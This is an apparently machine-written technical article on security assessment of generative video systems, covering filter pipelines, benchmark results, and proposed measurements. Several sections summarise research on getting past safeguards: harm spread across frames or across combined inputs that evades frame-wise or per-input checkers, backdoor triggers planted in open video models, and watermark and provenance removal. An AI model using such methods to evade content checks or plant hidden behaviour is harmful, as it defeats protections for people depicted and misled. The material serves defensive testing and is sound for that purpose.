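# Security assessment tools for generative video systems

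## What is a generative video system, and what is a security assessment of one?

A generative video system is software that produces new video from a written description, a still image, a sound recording or an existing clip. Most current ones also produce matching speech and sound effects. People use them through a website, an app or a programming interface (API), or download the model and run it on their own hardware. A security assessment of such a system is an organised attempt to find out how someone could deliberately make it fail. Assessors test whether a user can get prohibited material out of it, whether someone has planted hidden behaviour in it, and whether the marks that identify its output survive attempts to remove them.

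Here, "system" can mean the model, which is a large file of learned numbers and the code that runs it, or the service a company builds around the model, with checks before and after the model runs. Tests of the two give different results.

### One request, from prompt to clip

A user might ask a hosted service for a video of a cyclist riding through a market at dusk. OpenAI's Sora 2 is a convenient example of such a service because the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes the checks one by one. OpenAI closed Sora 2 in stages during 2026, on the dates given in its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*.

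A prompt filter first checks the user's input, before the model generates anything. Sora 2 used text and image classifiers for this, and a flag from any of them blocked the request. Blocking at this stage avoids the computation needed to render a video. But the filter can check only the text and uploads, because the clip does not exist yet.

Some services then rewrite the prompt. Kling 4.0, from the Chinese company Kuaishou, supplements, expands and polishes the user's prompt, according to IT之家's *快手可灵 AI 模型 Kling 4.0 全量上线，单次生成视频最长可达 30 秒*. The cyclist prompt may reach the model as a full paragraph about camera movement and evening light. This complicates testing because the text that produced the clip is no longer the text in the test set, and a failure could come from either.

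A text encoder, often a language model in its own right, converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. Those numbers go to the part that makes the picture, which in nearly all leading systems is a diffusion model or a close relative of one. Mei, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Video World Models*, set out the mathematics. In training, developers take a real clip $x_0$ and spoil it with random noise over $T$ small steps:

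$$q(x_t \mid x_{t-1}) = \mathcal{N}\left(x_t;\ \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1},\ \beta_t I\right)$$

Each step scales down the previous version slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, in amounts set by $\beta_t$. After enough steps, practically nothing of the clip remains. A neural network $\epsilon_\theta$ learns to estimate the noise $\epsilon$ in a noisy clip $x_t$ by minimising the average of $\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\|^2$. To generate a video, the model starts with noise, which OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) describes as looking like television static, and removes the estimated noise bit by bit, with the encoded prompt guiding each step.

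Doing this on full-size frames would take too much computation, so current models work on a compressed version of the video, called the latent space. The network is usually a transformer, the type of architecture language models use, because transformers can relate distant parts of the picture and distant moments of the clip to one another. A decoder then expands the compressed result into full-size frames.

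The initial static comes from a random number generator, and the number that starts the generator is called the render seed. With a different seed, the same prompt produces a different cyclist and a different market. The prompt can also produce a harmless clip with one seed and a prohibited clip with another, so a single harmless clip is weak evidence that the prompt is safe.

An output checker examines the generated frames before the user receives anything. Sora 2's checks covered video frames, a transcript of the audio and a written description of the scene. They combined classifiers for child sexual abuse material with a "reasoning monitor", a model that OpenAI had trained to apply its content policies. Video is harder to check than still images. A fifteen-second clip at 24 frames a second has 360 frames, and OpenAI's *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) mentions checks on "multiple" frames,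 which need not mean all of them. Video can also contain temporal harm, which appears only in the sequence while each frame looks innocent. An order-blind checker, whose verdict does not depend on frame order, cannot distinguish a harmful sequence from the same frames shuffled.

If the clip passes, the service marks it as machine-made. Sora 2 attached C2PA metadata, a signed record of origin in an industry-standard format, and put a visible moving watermark on downloads. Google uses SynthID, which embeds a watermark in the content that viewers cannot perceive. Some safeguards act only after the service delivers the clip. For example, OpenAI filtered Sora's public feed, took reports from users and penalised accounts.

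### Testing the model, testing the service

The chance that an unsafe clip reaches the user is a product of three terms:

$$P(\text{delivered}) = P(F)\times P(U \mid F)\times P(M \mid U, F)$$

Here $F$ is the event that the prompt gets past the prompt filter, $U$ that the model renders an unsafe clip, and $M$ that the output checker misses it. A test of the bare model measures only how often $U$ happens when no filter is applied. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of a set of hostile prompts pass the filter, the model renders an unsafe clip for 80% of those, and the checker misses 5% of the unsafe clips. The service then fails on 1.2% of the prompts. A bare-model test on the same set might well report a failure rate near 80%, and both figures would be correct.

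Multiplying separate measurements of the three stages works only if each later measurement is conditional on the earlier ones. Prompts that get past a filter are a selected group, probably more oblique than the rest, and their clips may be harder for the output checker to recognise. The clips may instead be milder and do less harm. An assessor has to test the whole chain to find out which.

To evaluate Sora 2, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the model, which tries to fulfil every request, and then passed the resulting clips to the production safety stack. The output checks caught 95.10% of the unsafe clips in the violence and gore category. That figure doesn't include whatever the prompt filter would have stopped earlier, and it doesn't measure how readily the released model produced such clips.

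Sometimes the gap between model and service is a deliberate product decision. Gemini Omni Flash, Google's video model, can change what a person says in an existing video. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* records that the company was restricting this ability while it worked out how to offer it safely. An assessor using a customer account might therefore never come across a capability that an assessor with direct access to the model would list.

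Whether to assess the bare model or the service built around it depends on what users can access. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's filters, so the assessment should test the bare model. For a hosted model, it should test the service, and several services may offer the same model. Pinggy's *Best Video Generation AI Models in 2026* (2026) notes that Runway, an American video company, offers Seedance, Kling and Veo inside its own app. A result from Kling's own website may not hold in Runway's app if the filters differ. Bare-model results are still useful for hosted systems because they indicate how much those systems rely on their filters.

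### Attackers, access and judges

Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the failures. It needs a threat model, which describes who the attacker is, what they want, and what access and resources they have. The attacker might be a teenager with a free account who wants a humiliating clip of a classmate, or a well-funded propaganda group with its own graphics processors. A safeguard that stops the teenager may be irrelevant to the propaganda group.

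A vulnerability is a reproducible way in which a system fails its safety or security requirements. Because the output depends on the render seed, the same prompt may cause a failure on only some attempts. A prompt that yields a prohibited clip on three seeds out of twenty is still reproducible, at a rate of 15%, and a developer who tries it once and sees nothing wrong has not refuted the report.

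Testers can have two main kinds of access. A black-box tester can send inputs and examine the responses, but often cannot tell which stage caused a refusal. A white-box tester can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations. Anyone can have white-box access to an open-weight model. Developers' own testers can also switch off one stage of a service at a time, as OpenAI in effect did with its helpful-only model.

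An assessment also needs a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether each clip is unsafe. In *T2VSafetyBench*, an early safety benchmark for text-to-video models, Miao, Zhu and colleagues (2024) took one frame per second from each clip, had GPT-4 assess the frames, and compared its assessments with those of human reviewers. The correlation exceeded 0.8 in most categories. That agreement is good but not perfect, and a different judge can produce a different failure rate for the same clips.

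### Benchmark, red-teaming, risk assessment

People use these three terms loosely, and a number from one activity often turns up as if it came from another.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tests, so an assessor can use it to compare different models or successive versions of the same model. T2VSafetyBench, for example, has 4,400 prompts in twelve categories, and over half of the prompts come from requests written by real users. Because the tests are fixed and known, however, developers can tune a system to pass them, and attackers have no reason to limit themselves to the prompts in the benchmark.

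In red-teaming, testers search for failures that someone can fix, and they change course as they learn. The number of failures they find depends heavily on how hard they looked, so it is a poor basis for ranking. Google DeepMind distinguishes red-teaming from static evaluations in its account of Omni Flash, where automated red-teaming "dynamically" complements both human red-teaming and static evaluations. The human red-teamers are outside the team that develops the model.

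OpenAI turned the adversarial prompts it gathered through red-teaming into an automated evaluation, which is a sensible way to check that old failures stay fixed. But those prompts came from people trying to cause failures, so the resulting percentages do not describe ordinary use.

A risk assessment is a judgement about expected harm. It depends on how many people will try to misuse the system, how often they will succeed, how bad the result will be and what will happen to the clip afterwards. Test results inform this judgement but do not settle it. In OpenAI's figures, the output checks missed about 49 of every 1,000 unsafe violent clips and 16 of every 1,000 sexual clips that used a person's likeness. The second miss rate is about a third of the first, but few people would say the second problem is a third as serious. OpenAI seems to have weighed expected harm in this way at launch, when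 it restricted uploads of images showing photorealistic people, left out video-to-video generation and admitted users by invitation.

### Content safety and classical security

All twelve categories in T2VSafetyBench, from pornography and gore to misinformation and trademark infringement, concern what a clip shows. Miao and colleagues call them "security risks", as is common in this literature, though a computer security specialist would more likely call them content safety risks. Classical security has three other concerns. Integrity means that nobody has altered the model, its training data or its provenance records without authority. Availability means that the service keeps working for legitimate users. This is a real worry where each request is expensive, and a 30-second clip from Alibaba's Wan 3.0 at the highest resolution has a list price of $6. Confidentiality means that uploaded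 faces and voices, private prompts and unreleased model weights stay private.

Security and content safety overlap. If an attacker tampers with a model so that a hidden trigger makes it produce prohibited clips, that breach of integrity causes a content harm. Sora's "characters" feature let people register their own face and voice, choose who could use them and withdraw that permission later. A fault in those permissions would have been an ordinary access-control bug that resulted in a deepfake. A content filter that looked only for nudity or violence would not have flagged it.

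### Systems in use at the end of 2026

The table lists prominent systems with their latest versions. Details on the newest hosted systems come from Mediasat's *Google launches Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash, cuts video generation price by 30%* (2026), ByteDance Seed's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), The Decoder's *Black Forest Labs makes FLUX 3 Video generally available* and the report on Kling above. Most of the other details come from Pinggy, a vendor's blog, and deserve a little more caution.

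| System | Developer | Access | Released | Longest single clip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash | Google | Hosted | November 2026 | 15 s | Mediasat |
| Kling 4.0 | Kuaishou | Hosted | October 2026 | 30 s | IT之家 |
| Wan 3.0 | Alibaba | Hosted | August 2026 | 30 s | Pinggy |
| Seedance 2.5 | ByteDance | Hosted | July 2026 | 30 s | ByteDance Seed |
| FLUX 3 Video | Black Forest Labs | Hosted | 2026 | 20 s | The Decoder |
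| Ray3.2 | Luma | Hosted | June 2026 | 20 s | Pinggy |
| Gen-4.5 | Runway | Hosted | December 2025 | 10 s | Pinggy |
| LTX-2.5 | Lightricks | Open-weight | August 2026 | 20 s | Pinggy |
| MiniMax H3 | MiniMax | Open-weight | July 2026 | 15 s | Pinggy |

The list will soon be out of date. ByteDance reportedly plans to release Seedance 3.0 in late December, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026), so a test report that names only "Seedance" is of little use because readers can't tell which version was tested.

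MiniMax H3 leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Video-T2V v2.1 (Open Weights)*, which ranks open-weight models by human preference, not safety. Pika H3 Flex is second, and the LTX models are well behind. Older open releases such as Alibaba's Wan 2.2 and Tencent's HunyuanVideo 1.5 are still available and run on a single consumer graphics card. Reduced versions of LTX-2.5 need as little as 12 GB of graphics memory. MiniMax's licence excludes the United States, the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea, but assessors whose threat model includes people who ignore licences have to treat the weights as available everywhere. Other companies also build on open-weight models. Utopai X, which was second on the text-to-video ranking with sound in October, derives from H3, and an assessor cannot assume that a finding about H3 still holds for it.

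## What should a security assessment tool measure?

Two assessors can test the same model version and report different results because one counted blocked prompts and the other counted harmful clips. A measurement specification prevents this by listing the properties under test and stating, for each one, the question to answer, the quantity to record and the access the tester needs. Most published safety benchmarks for video generators cover only some of these properties, mainly the content of the clips.

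### Prohibited content, category by category

The basic question is whether a user can get a clip that the service's rules forbid. The tool should record the attack success rate, which is the share of test cases in which the system delivers a clip that the judge labels unsafe. The tester needs only an ordinary account for a hosted service, or the downloaded weights for an open-weight model.

The tool should give this rate for each category of content. *Multi2AV-Safety* (Jiang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for models that generate video with sound, uses five categories: violence and gore, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, and politically sensitive content. Its overall rate is not comparable with one from T2VSafetyBench, and both overall rates depend on how many prompts the researchers included in each category.

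Jiang, Miao and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the clip shows the requested harm. If a request for hateful propaganda produces an unrelated gory scene, they count the attack as a failure, even though the user still received a gory scene. A tool should therefore record separately whether the clip contains the requested harm and whether it contains any harm. It should also record refusals separately from technical errors, because an error doesn't show that the system would have blocked the request.

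### Harm across frames and across inputs

Temporal harm needs its own line in the specification because a judge who looks at sampled frames can miss it. *BadVideo* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that harmful content spread over time could get past checks that examine frames one by one. The tester records the attack success rate for these cases, using a judge who watches the whole clip in order and with sound. To test the output checker, the tester also submits each harmful clip twice, once as generated and once with the frames shuffled. If the verdict never changes, the checker probably ignores frame order. This second test requires direct access to the checker, which outsiders rarely have.

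Harm can also arise from a combination of inputs. A photograph of a war memorial and a cheerful dance track are both harmless, but a clip that combines them may mock the dead. Jiang, Miao and colleagues measure this by counting how many of a request's inputs are harmful on their own. They call the result composed harm if none are, diluted harm if some are, and full harm if all are. A filter that examines each input separately cannot detect composed harm.

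Text, images, sound and video inputs can be combined in eleven ways. The tester records a success rate for each combination the system accepts, broken down by the number of harmful inputs. The test requires only an account with upload rights, but people must first judge each input on its own. Different generators in that benchmark did worst on different combinations, so a text-only test is a poor guide to the rest. The model judges missed some harm that came from sound and picture together, and the researchers used human experts for the published rates.

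### Real people

Whether a clip of a real person is misuse often depends on consent, which the frames do not show. A clip of a woman singing in her kitchen may be a birthday greeting she made herself, or a former partner may have made it from her photograph without her consent. A judge who sees only the clip cannot tell which, so the tester has to decide the consent status of each case in advance and store it with the case.

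Testing whether a service requires consent to depict a real person takes volunteers. For each volunteer, the tester requests the same harmless scene with the person's permission, without it, and after the person has withdrawn it. The tester records how often the service delivers a clip in which acquaintances recognise the person, counting face and voice separately because a service may protect only one. The tester also records the delay between withdrawal and the first refusal. An ordinary account is enough unless the developer has withheld the relevant feature from customers, as Google did with part of Gemini Omni Flash.

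### Over-refusal, languages and repeated attempts

All 11,024 requests in Multi2AV-Safety are harmful, so a guard model that blocked everything would catch 100% of them. The tester therefore also has to measure over-refusal, the share of legitimate requests that the system blocks. The most informative requests for this are legitimate but resemble prohibited ones. Examples are a training film for surgeons, a news report from a war, or a sex education video. For their benchmark, Jiang, Miao and colleagues paired each harmful text with a harmless rewrite that kept the same people, objects and setting, and pairs like these would suit an over-refusal test well. The tester should report results for everyday requests separately, because a high refusal rate on difficult cases is a poor measure of what most customers experience.

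To compare languages, the tester needs competent translations of the same harmful and legitimate requests, and records both rates in each language. A low attack success rate in Swahili might mean that the filter handles Swahili well, or that the model barely understands Swahili and renders something unrelated. The tester can tell which by recording how often the model follows the legitimate Swahili requests. The output checker needs a separate test in each language, using clips with speech or on-screen text in that language.

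Results vary with the render seed, so the tool should store every attempt, along with the seed if the service reveals it. It should report both the failure rate per attempt and the share of prompts that led to at least one failure within a stated number of attempts. This requires only an account with the service, though control over the seed makes failures much easier to reproduce.

### Hidden behaviour in weights or training data

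A model with a backdoor can pass a content benchmark because it behaves normally until a hidden trigger appears in its input. Wang and colleagues studied this risk for users who download a model and pay an outside contractor to fine-tune it (train it further for a particular job). They planted backdoors in two open models, LaVie and Open-Sora. Human reviewers found the planted content in 79.5% to 93.5% of triggered clips, depending on the model and the type of content. On prompts without the trigger, every tampered version of LaVie scored better than the original on a standard measure of video quality, so a customer who checked only quality would have accepted the tampered model.

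In *BadAction*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a different fault in an interactive model, which generates video in response to a user's steering commands. After the trigger, the picture froze and stopped responding to commands. The attack worked in 91% of cases on average when the trigger was in the commands alone. A frozen street scene contains nothing prohibited, so a content test would record no failure.

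No number of ordinary requests can prove that a model has no backdoor, so the specification has to call for narrower checks. A tester can compare checksums to establish whether the file is identical to the one the developer published. Matching checksums don't rule out tampering with the developer's own training data, so the tester should also record what share of the training and fine-tuning data has a documented origin. To test the inspection procedure itself, a colleague plants harmless triggers in copies of the model, and the tester records how many the procedure finds. These checks require the weights and the training records, so a customer of a hosted service can't do them.

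### Small input changes and wasted computation

A system can also fail by producing a bad clip for a reasonable request. Li, Min and colleagues (2025), in *T2VAttack*, changed or added single words in prompts for four open models while keeping the meaning close to the original. They measured the damage as a drop in score:

$$\text{drop} = f(G(X)) - f(G(X'))$$

Here $X$ is the original prompt, $X'$ the altered one, $G$ the video model and $f$ a score for the clip. $f$ measures either how well the clip matches the original prompt or how much movement there is between neighbouring frames. One-word changes substantially reduced both scores.

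The test needs no access to the model's internals, so an assessor can run it on a hosted service. Scores for the same prompt also vary with the render seed, so the assessor should measure that variation first and count only drops that exceed it. A person should also check the movement score, because a calm shot may suit some prompts.

Wasted computation is an availability problem. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) describes inputs crafted to make an AI system use far more computation than usual, which raises costs and can make the service unusable for others. To notice such inputs, a tester has to know how much computation the system normally uses. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) compared seven open text-to-video models at their default settings and found that energy use per clip ranged from 0.14 watt-hours for AnimateDiff to over 415 for the largest Wan 2.1 model. Energy use differs so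 much between models that each needs its own baseline.

For one model at fixed settings, generation time can be very stable. LTX-Video took 9.7 seconds per clip, with a standard deviation of 0.01 seconds, as expected of a diffusion model that runs a fixed number of steps over a fixed number of frames. The more likely weak points are the settings users can change and the language models around the generator, such as the prompt rewriter and some output checkers, because the length of their outputs varies. *VidDoS* (Tang et al., 2026) studies attacks that slow down language models that take video as input, and a service might use such a model as a checker.

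The tester should record time and energy for each component and compare the slowest requests with typical ones at the same settings. This requires server logs, since waiting time includes time spent in the queue. *Securing AI Systems* recommends cut-off limits that stop a request after a set amount of time or energy. If the service has these limits, the tester should record how often they stop legitimate requests and what happens when a checker runs out of time. If the service then releases the clip unchecked, a delay can let through content that the checker would have blocked.

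### Reproduced training material and leaked instructions

A model that has memorised part of its training data can reproduce someone's copyrighted film or private footage. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models*, measure this separately for content and for motion. For content, they compare every frame $G_i$ of the generated clip with every frame $T_j$ of a training video and keep the highest similarity:

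$$\text{content score} = \max_{i,j}\ \text{sim}(G_i, T_j)$$

A network trained to recognise copied images computes the similarity, and a score above 0.4 counts as memorised. An earlier method compared whole videos. The new method takes the highest score from any frame, so a single copied frame is enough, which makes sense if that frame shows someone's face. The new score also agreed better with human labels on 1,000 clips. Its F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.919, compared with 0.814 for the earlier method.

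Motion can also identify people, for example by their gait. The motion score compares the direction in which each part of the picture moves over three consecutive frame transitions. Filtering out static shots and simple camera pans, which look alike in unrelated videos, raised the score's F1 against human labels from a mediocre 0.633 to 0.870.

Chen and colleagues then tested four open text-to-video models. Between 3.8% and 20.2% of the clips reproduced training content, and between 19.3% and 33.1% reproduced training motion. These figures are far higher than ordinary use would produce, because the researchers used 500 captions from the most duplicated videos in the training set, which a model is most likely to memorise. But the figures also exclude copies from the private collections that three of the models had trained on, which the researchers could not search. All four models are now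 old, but the method still works, though only for someone who has the training data.

A tester without access to the training data can try membership inference, which estimates whether a particular video was in the training set. *VidLeaks* (2026) develops such tests for text-to-video models. In the strongest version, the tester trains a classifier on videos known to be in or out of the training set, then uses it to estimate the probability that each new video was included. A film studio might use this to check whether a model trained on its catalogue. But a high probability means only that the model probably trained on the video, and the model may never reproduce it.

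Developers can also check for memorisation during generation. Chen and colleagues found that a memorised prompt steers the model unusually strongly towards one result, and that this effect is measurable from the first noise-removal step. Measuring it at that step took 0.7 seconds and separated memorised from new content fairly well, with an AUC of 0.892, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Waiting for all fifty steps raised the AUC to 0.978 but took 35 seconds. The signal comes from inside the model, so a black-box tester cannot use it.

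Services may also leak their system instructions, the hidden text that directs a prompt rewriter or checker. An outsider who obtains what looks like these instructions cannot confirm that they are genuine. The developer can confirm leaks by placing a unique, harmless string in the instructions and counting how often it appears in rewritten prompts, error messages, on-screen text or speech.

### Watermarks and provenance records after ordinary editing

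Someone may trim a clip, send it through a messaging app and upload it twice before viewers see it. *COVER* (2026), which proposes a watermark designed to withstand compression, argues that a watermark is useless unless it survives this kind of processing. The tester needs two error rates for each type of edit: the share of marked clips in which the detector no longer finds the mark (the miss rate) and the share of unmarked clips in which it finds one (the false-alarm rate). A detector can lower one rate by letting the other rise, so the miss rate means little without the false-alarm rate.

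Many invisible watermarks carry a string of $n$ bits. The detector reads the bits from the clip and declares a match if at least $k$ of them agree with the expected string. If unmarked video yields random bits, the chance of a false match is

$$P(k,n)=\sum_{i=k}^{n}\binom{n}{i}\,2^{-n}$$

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, calculate that a 256-bit watermark needs 167 matching bits to keep the false-alarm rate below one in a million. This calculation assumes the bits are random. To show by testing, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than one in a thousand, a tester would need to see no false alarms in 3,688 independent unmarked clips. The paper's own video test produced no false alarms in six clips, but that result alone is compatible with a true rate as high as 46%.

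*VideoMarkBench* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a larger test, which applied four watermarking methods to 1,350 clips generated by three video models. Without edits, the rates of missed and false marks were both close to zero. Averaging, swapping or dropping frames did little damage. Compression did more, and all four methods began to miss marks once it was strong enough to make the picture noticeably worse. No ordinary edit created many false marks. Deliberate attacks are a harder test, and attackers with full access to the detector could remove and forge the marks of all three methods the researchers were able to test that way.

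Smaller tests gave similar results. *VideoShield* (2025), which embeds its watermark during generation, reports a significant loss only under compression stronger than the usual range. In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025), Meta's VideoSeal watermark survived a speed change in all five generated clips and survived added noise in four.

A tool should report the worst clip alongside the average, because averages can hide failures. Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance company but tested other groups' watermarks, found that two leading video watermarks kept about 98% of their bits on average after common compression. Each still fell below the 95% pass mark on one of the six clips. Doubling the watermark's strength fixed this but made the picture worse. A tool should also record the hardware, because some watermark bits changed between two types of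 processor that convert colours differently.

Someone can also use an image-to-video model to animate a photograph that already has a watermark. According to the review *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), the detection rate for one robust still-image watermark fell to 36.3% after conversion to video. *WaTeRFlow* (2025) measures the share of watermark bits the detector can recover from each generated frame, which shows whether the watermark fades as the clip goes on.

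C2PA metadata is more fragile than a watermark. Its signature covers the exact file, so a re-encoded copy no longer matches, and a screen recording has no metadata. Social media platforms also routinely strip metadata on upload (*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, 2026). The tester should upload marked clips to real platforms, download them again, and record how many still have a valid provenance record. For the rest, the tester should check whether a watermark or a fingerprint (a short code computed from the content that a service can look up in a registry) leads back to the record. The first measurement requires only an account on each platform. The watermark check requires the detector, which many developers keep private, and the fingerprint check requires access to the registry.

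### Recording each layer as well as the whole

An end-to-end rate measures what users can get, but it doesn't identify what the developer needs to repair. It may also stay the same when a new model version renders harmful requests more readily, if a better prompt filter blocks more of them. Another company offering the same model with a weaker filter would then have a problem that nobody had measured.

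The tool should store the prompt filter's verdict, the rewritten prompt, the judge's verdict on the clip, the output checker's verdict and what the user finally received. In a closed test environment, the developer can let each check record its decision without enforcing it. Every request then reaches the model and every clip reaches the output checker, so the tool can measure the conditional probabilities needed to calculate the share of unsafe clips delivered. Where the law forbids generating the material even for a test, the developer can test only the prompt filter this way.

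Testing each layer separately is a poor substitute for testing them together. Jiang, Miao and colleagues measured how often generators produced the requested harm and, in a separate test, how often guard models flagged the same requests. On 1,849 requests that combined text with an image, MiniMax H3 produced the harm in 76.85% of cases, and a guard model called GuardReasoner-Omni missed 28.93% of the requests. If a company put that guard in front of H3 and blocked everything it flagged, about 22% of the requests would end in a harmful clip, assuming the two kinds of failure were unrelated. The share could be as low as 6% if the guard mostly missed requests that H3 couldn't carry out anyway, or as high as 29% if H3 carried out every request the guard missed. The published percentages are consistent with all three figures, but recording both results for each request would show the actual share.

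The end-to-end run is still necessary because layers affect one another. A rewriter can change a harmless prompt in a way that causes a later check to flag it, and two checks that each block a few legitimate requests can together block noticeably more.

In the table, "yes" means the work described above provides a fixed test and metric for the property, and researchers have already used them on several video generators. "Partly" means the test covers only some of the property, and "build" means the assessor has to assemble a test.

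| Property | What to record | Access needed | Established test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited content | Attack success rate per category, for the requested harm and for any harm | Account or weights | Yes: T2VSafetyBench; Jiang, Miao and colleagues |
| Temporal harm | Success rate judged on whole clips; checker's verdict with frames in order and shuffled | Account; checker for the second part | Partly: Jiang, Miao and colleagues |
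| Combined inputs | Success rate per input combination and number of harmful inputs | Account with uploads | Yes: Jiang, Miao and colleagues |
| Likeness | Recognisable clips delivered, by consent status; delay after withdrawal | Account and volunteers | Build |
| Over-refusal | Share of legitimate requests blocked, difficult and everyday | Account | Build |
| Languages | Success and over-refusal rates per language; how well the model follows harmless requests | Account and translators | Build |
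| Repeated attempts | Result of every attempt; share of prompts that fail within a set number | Account; seed control if possible | Build |
| Hidden behaviour | Checksum match; share of data with documented origin; planted test triggers found | Weights and training records | Build |
| Small input changes | Drop in prompt match and movement, beyond variation between seeds | Account | Yes: Li and colleagues |
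| Wasted computation | Time and energy per component; slowest against typical requests | Server logs | Build |
| Reproduced training material | Share of clips above the similarity threshold, for content and motion | Training data | Yes, if the data are available: Chen and colleagues |
| Leaked instructions | Appearances of a planted string | Developer | Build |
| Watermark survival | Miss and false-alarm rates per edit; worst clip | Detector | Yes: Jiang, Guo and colleagues |
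| Provenance records | Share still valid after upload; share recoverable | Platform accounts; detector or registry | Partly: Kazempourradi and colleagues |
| Contribution of each layer | Every layer's verdict on every request, stored together | Developer | Partly: Jiang, Miao and colleagues |

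## What do the existing safety benchmarks test, and what have they found?

The first public safety benchmarks for video generators, in 2024, used only written prompts. Later ones added a starting image, and one from 2026 combines text, pictures, sound and video. The failure rates they report range from 0% to 100%, and Runway's Gen2 reached both extremes in the same study. An automated judge classified none of its clips as unsafe when researchers requested gore, and all of them as unsafe when they requested public figures. Interpreting these rates requires knowing how the researchers chose their requests and what they counted as unsafe.

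### T2VSafetyBench

Miao and colleagues derived the twelve categories in T2VSafetyBench (2024) from the usage policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta's language model Llama 2, and from a survey of dozens of AI safety practitioners. One category, "temporal risk", is what earlier sections called temporal harm. It comes in three types. A series of harmless-looking poses can add up to an unsafe action, an object can gradually turn into something unsafe, or elements such as subtitles can carry a harmful meaning only in sequence. A billboard that displays an obscenity one half at a time would be an example of the last type.

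Of the 4,400 prompts, real users of text-to-video tools wrote 2,325, GPT-4 wrote 1,230 that the researchers then edited, and 845 came from published attack methods. To find the user-written prompts, the researchers ran Detoxify, a classifier for toxic text, on VidProM, a collection of 1.67 million user prompts, and reviewed by hand only those it rated above 0.8. This probably favoured crudely worded prompts over harmful requests in polite language, so a prompt filter that works in a similar way to Detoxify may look better on this benchmark than it would in practice.

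The researchers tested two commercial services, Pika and Gen2, and two downloadable models, Stable Video Diffusion and Open-Sora 1.1. Each model generated four clips per prompt, between 3 and 16 seconds long. Sixty volunteers watched the full clips, with at least three assigned to each, while GPT-4 judged one frame per second. The table gives the share of clips the volunteers considered unsafe and the correlation between their assessments and GPT-4's.

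| Category | Pika | Gen2 | Stable Video Diffusion | Open-Sora | Correlation with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography | 30.4% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 49.8% | 0.845 |
| Borderline pornography | 51.3% | 31.1% | 5.7% | 24.1% | 0.867 |
| Violence | 65.6% | 55.2% | 56.2% | 95.2% | 0.832 |
| Gore | 91.1% | 4.0% | 24.3% | 61.8% | 0.856 |
| Public figures | 96.4% | 100.0% | 82.5% | 87.2% | 0.818 |
| Discrimination | 28.7% | 16.2% | 44.7% | 30.7% | 0.829 |
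| Political sensitivity | 14.3% | 67.2% | 49.6% | 24.5% | 0.709 |
| Illegal activities | 58.3% | 49.9% | 66.5% | 47.5% | 0.682 |
| Disturbing content | 97.8% | 35.9% | 63.0% | 83.2% | 0.602 |
| Misinformation | 72.8% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.6% | 0.755 |
| Copyright and trademarks | 10.3% | 71.6% | 85.5% | 41.8% | 0.880 |
| Temporal risk | 90.6% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 0.889 |
| Average | 59.0% | 40.9% | 46.8% | 52.1% | 0.826 |

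The safeguards around each model explain part of the pattern. Gen2 had an output checker, Pika had a prompt filter, Stable Video Diffusion had both and Open-Sora had neither. The two systems with output checkers delivered almost no pornography. Pika's prompt filter recognised politically sensitive keywords, which explains its low rate in that category. None of the four had a dedicated check for public figures, and all did badly in that category. But the study tested only one model with each arrangement of safeguards, so it cannot separate the effect of a filter from that of the model's training. Miao and colleagues attribute Gen2's low rate for gore to training, for example, because its clips contained no blood.

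Whether Pika or Open-Sora ranks last on average depends on who judges the clips and on whether a visible logo counts as a safety failure. The volunteers rated Pika worst, at 59.0%, while GPT-4 rated it slightly better than Open-Sora, at 53.4% against 53.9%. Each average also gives a trademark the same weight as a mutilated body. Without the copyright and trademark category, GPT-4's figures become 57.1% for Pika and 54.7% for Open-Sora, so GPT-4 also rates Pika worst.

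GPT-4 agreed least with the volunteers on disturbing content. It rated 73.4% of Pika's clips in that category unsafe, while the volunteers rated 97.8% unsafe. Miao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 fails to recognise what frightens people when there is no blood. They argue that sampling one frame per second, or about three frames from each three-second Pika clip, was enough because the clips changed only gradually. That argument depends on the limits of 2024 video models and may not hold for newer ones.

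SafeSora, also from 2024, is a dataset of human preferences that Dai and colleagues built for training video models towards safer output. According to the comparison of benchmarks by Jiang and colleagues, it covers only written prompts that ask for harm directly. Jiang and colleagues took some of the starting material for Multi2AV-Safety from SafeSora and some from T2VSafetyBench. Training a model on SafeSora may therefore raise its score on Multi2AV-Safety without improving its safety as much on other requests.

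### When a weak model looks safe

In the temporal row of the table, Pika's rate is over twenty times that of any other model. Pika could render continuous movement, changing subtitles and people turning into something else, and the other three models mostly could not. When asked for a harmful transformation, they produced clips in which little changed, and the judges correctly labelled these safe. Miao and colleagues therefore do not conclude that the other three had better safeguards.

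Other low unsafe rates in the table also came from models failing to understand or depict what a prompt described. Open-Sora, which had no filters, produced unsafe clips for half of the pornographic prompts but only a quarter of the borderline ones, because it missed the innuendo. All four models had fairly low rates for discrimination, which the researchers attributed to the difficulty of depicting such an abstract concept. Some attack prompts failed against Open-Sora because they contained gibberish that it could not interpret.

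An attack success rate can be low either because a safeguard blocked the requests or because the model could not generate what the user asked for. The developer can keep a safeguard in the next version, but protection that comes from the model's limitations will disappear as soon as the model improves.

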